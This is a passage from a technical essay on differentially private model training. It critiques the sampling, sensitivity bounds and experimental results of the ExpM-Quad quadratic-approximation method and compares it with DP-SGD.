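Suppose two valleys of equal depth are separated by a ridge on which the risk is higher by 0.01. At k = 5,000, a model on the ridge has e⁻⁵⁰ times the density of one in a valley, so a walk with small steps needs something like 10²¹ steps to cross. With a shorter walk, the released model comes from whichever valley the walk entered first. One record might determine which valley that is, and the walk may appear to have converged even though it has never crossed the ridge.

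Chen, Chewi and colleagues extend their bounds to densities that are not log-concave but satisfy a log-Sobolev or Poincaré inequality. Each inequality has a constant that is larger when probability moves less easily between regions, and the number of queries grows with this constant. For two valleys like these, the constant is of order e⁵⁰.

Another approach is to train a normalising flow, a neural network that turns simple random numbers into samples whose density can be computed. In 2024 Bridges, Tombs and Stanley used flows to approximate the exponential mechanism for deep learning. Tran, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *An exponential mechanism based on quadratic approximations for fine-tuning machine learning models*, note that the evidence for this approach is mainly experimental. A privacy guarantee would require a proof that the flow's distribution is close enough to the target,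 and nobody knows how to measure the difference.

One can train a flow p by minimising its free energy, which equals (1/k)·KL(p‖p*) − (1/k)·log C(Z). One observes only this total during training, so without C(Z) one cannot tell how far p is from p*. The divergence would also have to be tiny. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by the square root of half the divergence, so using it to guarantee an η of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ requires a divergence of about 10⁻¹³.

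### A quadratic loss around pretrained weights

Tran and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the loss with one that is easy to sample from. Their method, ExpM-Quad, is for fine-tuning: the owner has a network already trained on other data, with weights w, and wants to adapt it to a small private dataset. If the two datasets are similar, good weights should lie near w, where a quadratic function may approximate the loss well. The penalised risk becomes

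F̃(h, Z) = g·(h − w) + ½(h − w)ᵀH(h − w) + (λ/2)‖h − w‖².

Here g is the average gradient of the loss at w, and H is an average matrix of curvatures. The last term penalises distance from the pretrained weights. H is computed with the Gauss–Newton approximation, which leaves out the second derivatives of the network itself. This takes less computation than the full matrix and gives no negative curvature, so exp(−kF̃) is log-concave even though the network's real loss is not convex.

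Both g and H are averages over records, so this is Wang, Lei and Fienberg's recipe with a substitute loss. A poor approximation makes the model less accurate but does not weaken the privacy proof. The allowed models are those within a distance R of w. If ḡ and H̄ bound the sizes of any possible record's gradient and matrix, one record's contribution is at most Rḡ + R²H̄/2 in absolute value. With at least N records, replacing one changes F̃ by at most

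Δ = (2Rḡ + R²H̄)/N.

The second term could be half as large, because both records' matrices are non-negative in every direction and partly cancel. With k = ε/(2Δ), the density is a normal density with mean w − (H + λI)⁻¹g and covariance (H + λI)⁻¹/k, truncated to the ball.

A large network has too many weights for this, so Tran and colleagues sample along a few random directions. They draw a matrix A with p̃ perpendicular columns of length 1, without looking at the data, and release w + Aξ, where ξ is a vector of p̃ entries drawn from the corresponding normal distribution. The sensitivity bound stays the same.

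Their theorem on how much improvement this loses is weak. To guarantee a fraction f of the best possible improvement in F̃, it requires at least 2κfp directions, where p is the number of weights in the network and κ is the condition number of H + λI. With 400 directions and 6,722 weights, it guarantees at most 3% of the improvement, even in the best case of κ = 1. The experiments did far better.

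### Is the draw exact, and is the sensitivity private?

Tran and colleagues describe the draw as exact sampling from a normal distribution, but their sensitivity bound holds only inside the ball of radius R. On the whole space, the difference between two records' quadratics is unbounded, so an untruncated normal draw would have no pure privacy guarantee. They therefore truncate the distribution to the ball, using either rejection sampling or Gibbs sampling. Rejection sampling discards draws outside the ball and is exact. Gibbs sampling, which redraws one coordinate at a time from a one-dimensional truncated normal, is a random walk and only approximates the target. They used Gibbs sampling in all their tests and give no bound on its error.

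Rejection can be impractical. Suppose ḡ = 10, H̄ = 100, R = 0.1, λ = 1 and ε = 1, with 20,000 records and 400 directions. Then k is about 3,300, and a normal draw typically lands 0.35 from its mean. Fewer than one draw in 10¹⁰⁰ would fall inside a ball of radius 0.1. The Gaussian calibration for quadratic penalties would help, since F̃ is strongly convex and the difference between two records' terms has a slope of at most 30 in the ball. At μ = 0.5 it allows k to be about 110,000, which reduces the typical distance to 0.06, and rejection would then work well if the mean is close to w.

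The sensitivity is a more serious problem because the bounds ḡ and H̄ must cover every possible record. In the experiments, Tran and colleagues took the largest values in the private training data and multiplied them by 1.1. These maxima come from one or two extreme records, and the privacy analysis does not account for using them. A new record could also exceed the maxima by more than 10%, and the stated ε would then be too low.

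The maxima affect the output through k. With the numbers above, a single record that doubled the largest Jacobian norm (the size of the network's derivatives with respect to its weights) would double ḡ, quadruple H̄ and make the variance of the draw 2.7 times as large. At a high ε, where the ball cuts off few draws, an attacker who knew the other records could estimate the variance from one released model to within about 7%. Choosing a penalty weight by looking at the records has the same flaw.

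The ε values in the experiments are therefore nominal. An owner could correct this by choosing ḡ and H̄ in advance and scaling down any record's gradient or matrix that exceeds its limit. The bound would then hold for every record, with some loss of accuracy.

### How ExpM-Quad performed

Tran and colleagues compared ExpM-Quad with DP-SGD, the standard private method for neural networks. DP-SGD is a version of noisy gradient descent that caps the length of each record's gradient before adding noise.

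The image test used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A small network with 6,722 weights was trained on 20,000 clean images and then fine-tuned on 20,000 images with added noise. Before fine-tuning, the network classified 95.29% of clean test images correctly but only 80.30% of noisy ones.

The medical test used records of intensive-care stays to predict whether the patient would die. A linear model was trained on 15,000 stays in eICU, which covers more than 200 US hospitals, then fine-tuned on 15,000 stays in MIMIC-IV, which comes from a single medical centre. Half of the patients in each sample had died, and the features were 200 diagnosis, procedure and medication codes chosen using the eICU data. A third, synthetic test fitted a sine curve.

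| Test | Model | Directions sampled | ε at which ExpM-Quad beat the pretrained model | Compared with DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine curve | 181 weights | 20 | 1 | Better at large ε |
| MNIST | 6,722 weights | 400 | 1 | Worse at small ε, better at large ε |
| MIMIC-IV | Linear, 200 features | 20 | 5 | Better at large ε |

At large ε on MNIST, ExpM-Quad with 400 directions matched ordinary training with the same squared-error loss. Neither was competitive with ordinary training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The radius mattered a great deal. Values of 0.1 and 0.15 worked best, while 0.01 kept the model too close to the pretrained weights and 0.5 required too much randomness. Tran and colleagues compared these radii on the private task, so the comparison caused some privacy loss that ε does not count.

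The MIMIC-IV result barely tests the quadratic approximation, because squared error in a linear model is exactly quadratic. In this case, ExpM-Quad is the ordinary exponential mechanism on a small ball around w. It needed ε = 5 to improve on the pretrained model. At that ε, an attacker who is initially 50% confident about one record can become 99.3% confident, even if the guarantee holds.

The comparison with DP-SGD is also hard to interpret. DP-SGD hardly improved as ε rose. In the sine test, this was true even up to ε = 50, where the noise should be small. Tran and colleagues attribute this to a flat loss around the pretrained weights, where small or noisy steps make no progress. But ordinary gradient descent did improve the models, so poorly chosen DP-SGD settings are at least as likely an explanation.

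They list as an advantage that one Gibbs run produces hundreds of candidate models, and each curve for ExpM-Quad averages 500 of them. A data owner may release only one at the stated ε. Under basic composition, releasing all 500 at ε = 1 each would give a total ε of 500, and choosing the most accurate one on private records would require a private selection step.
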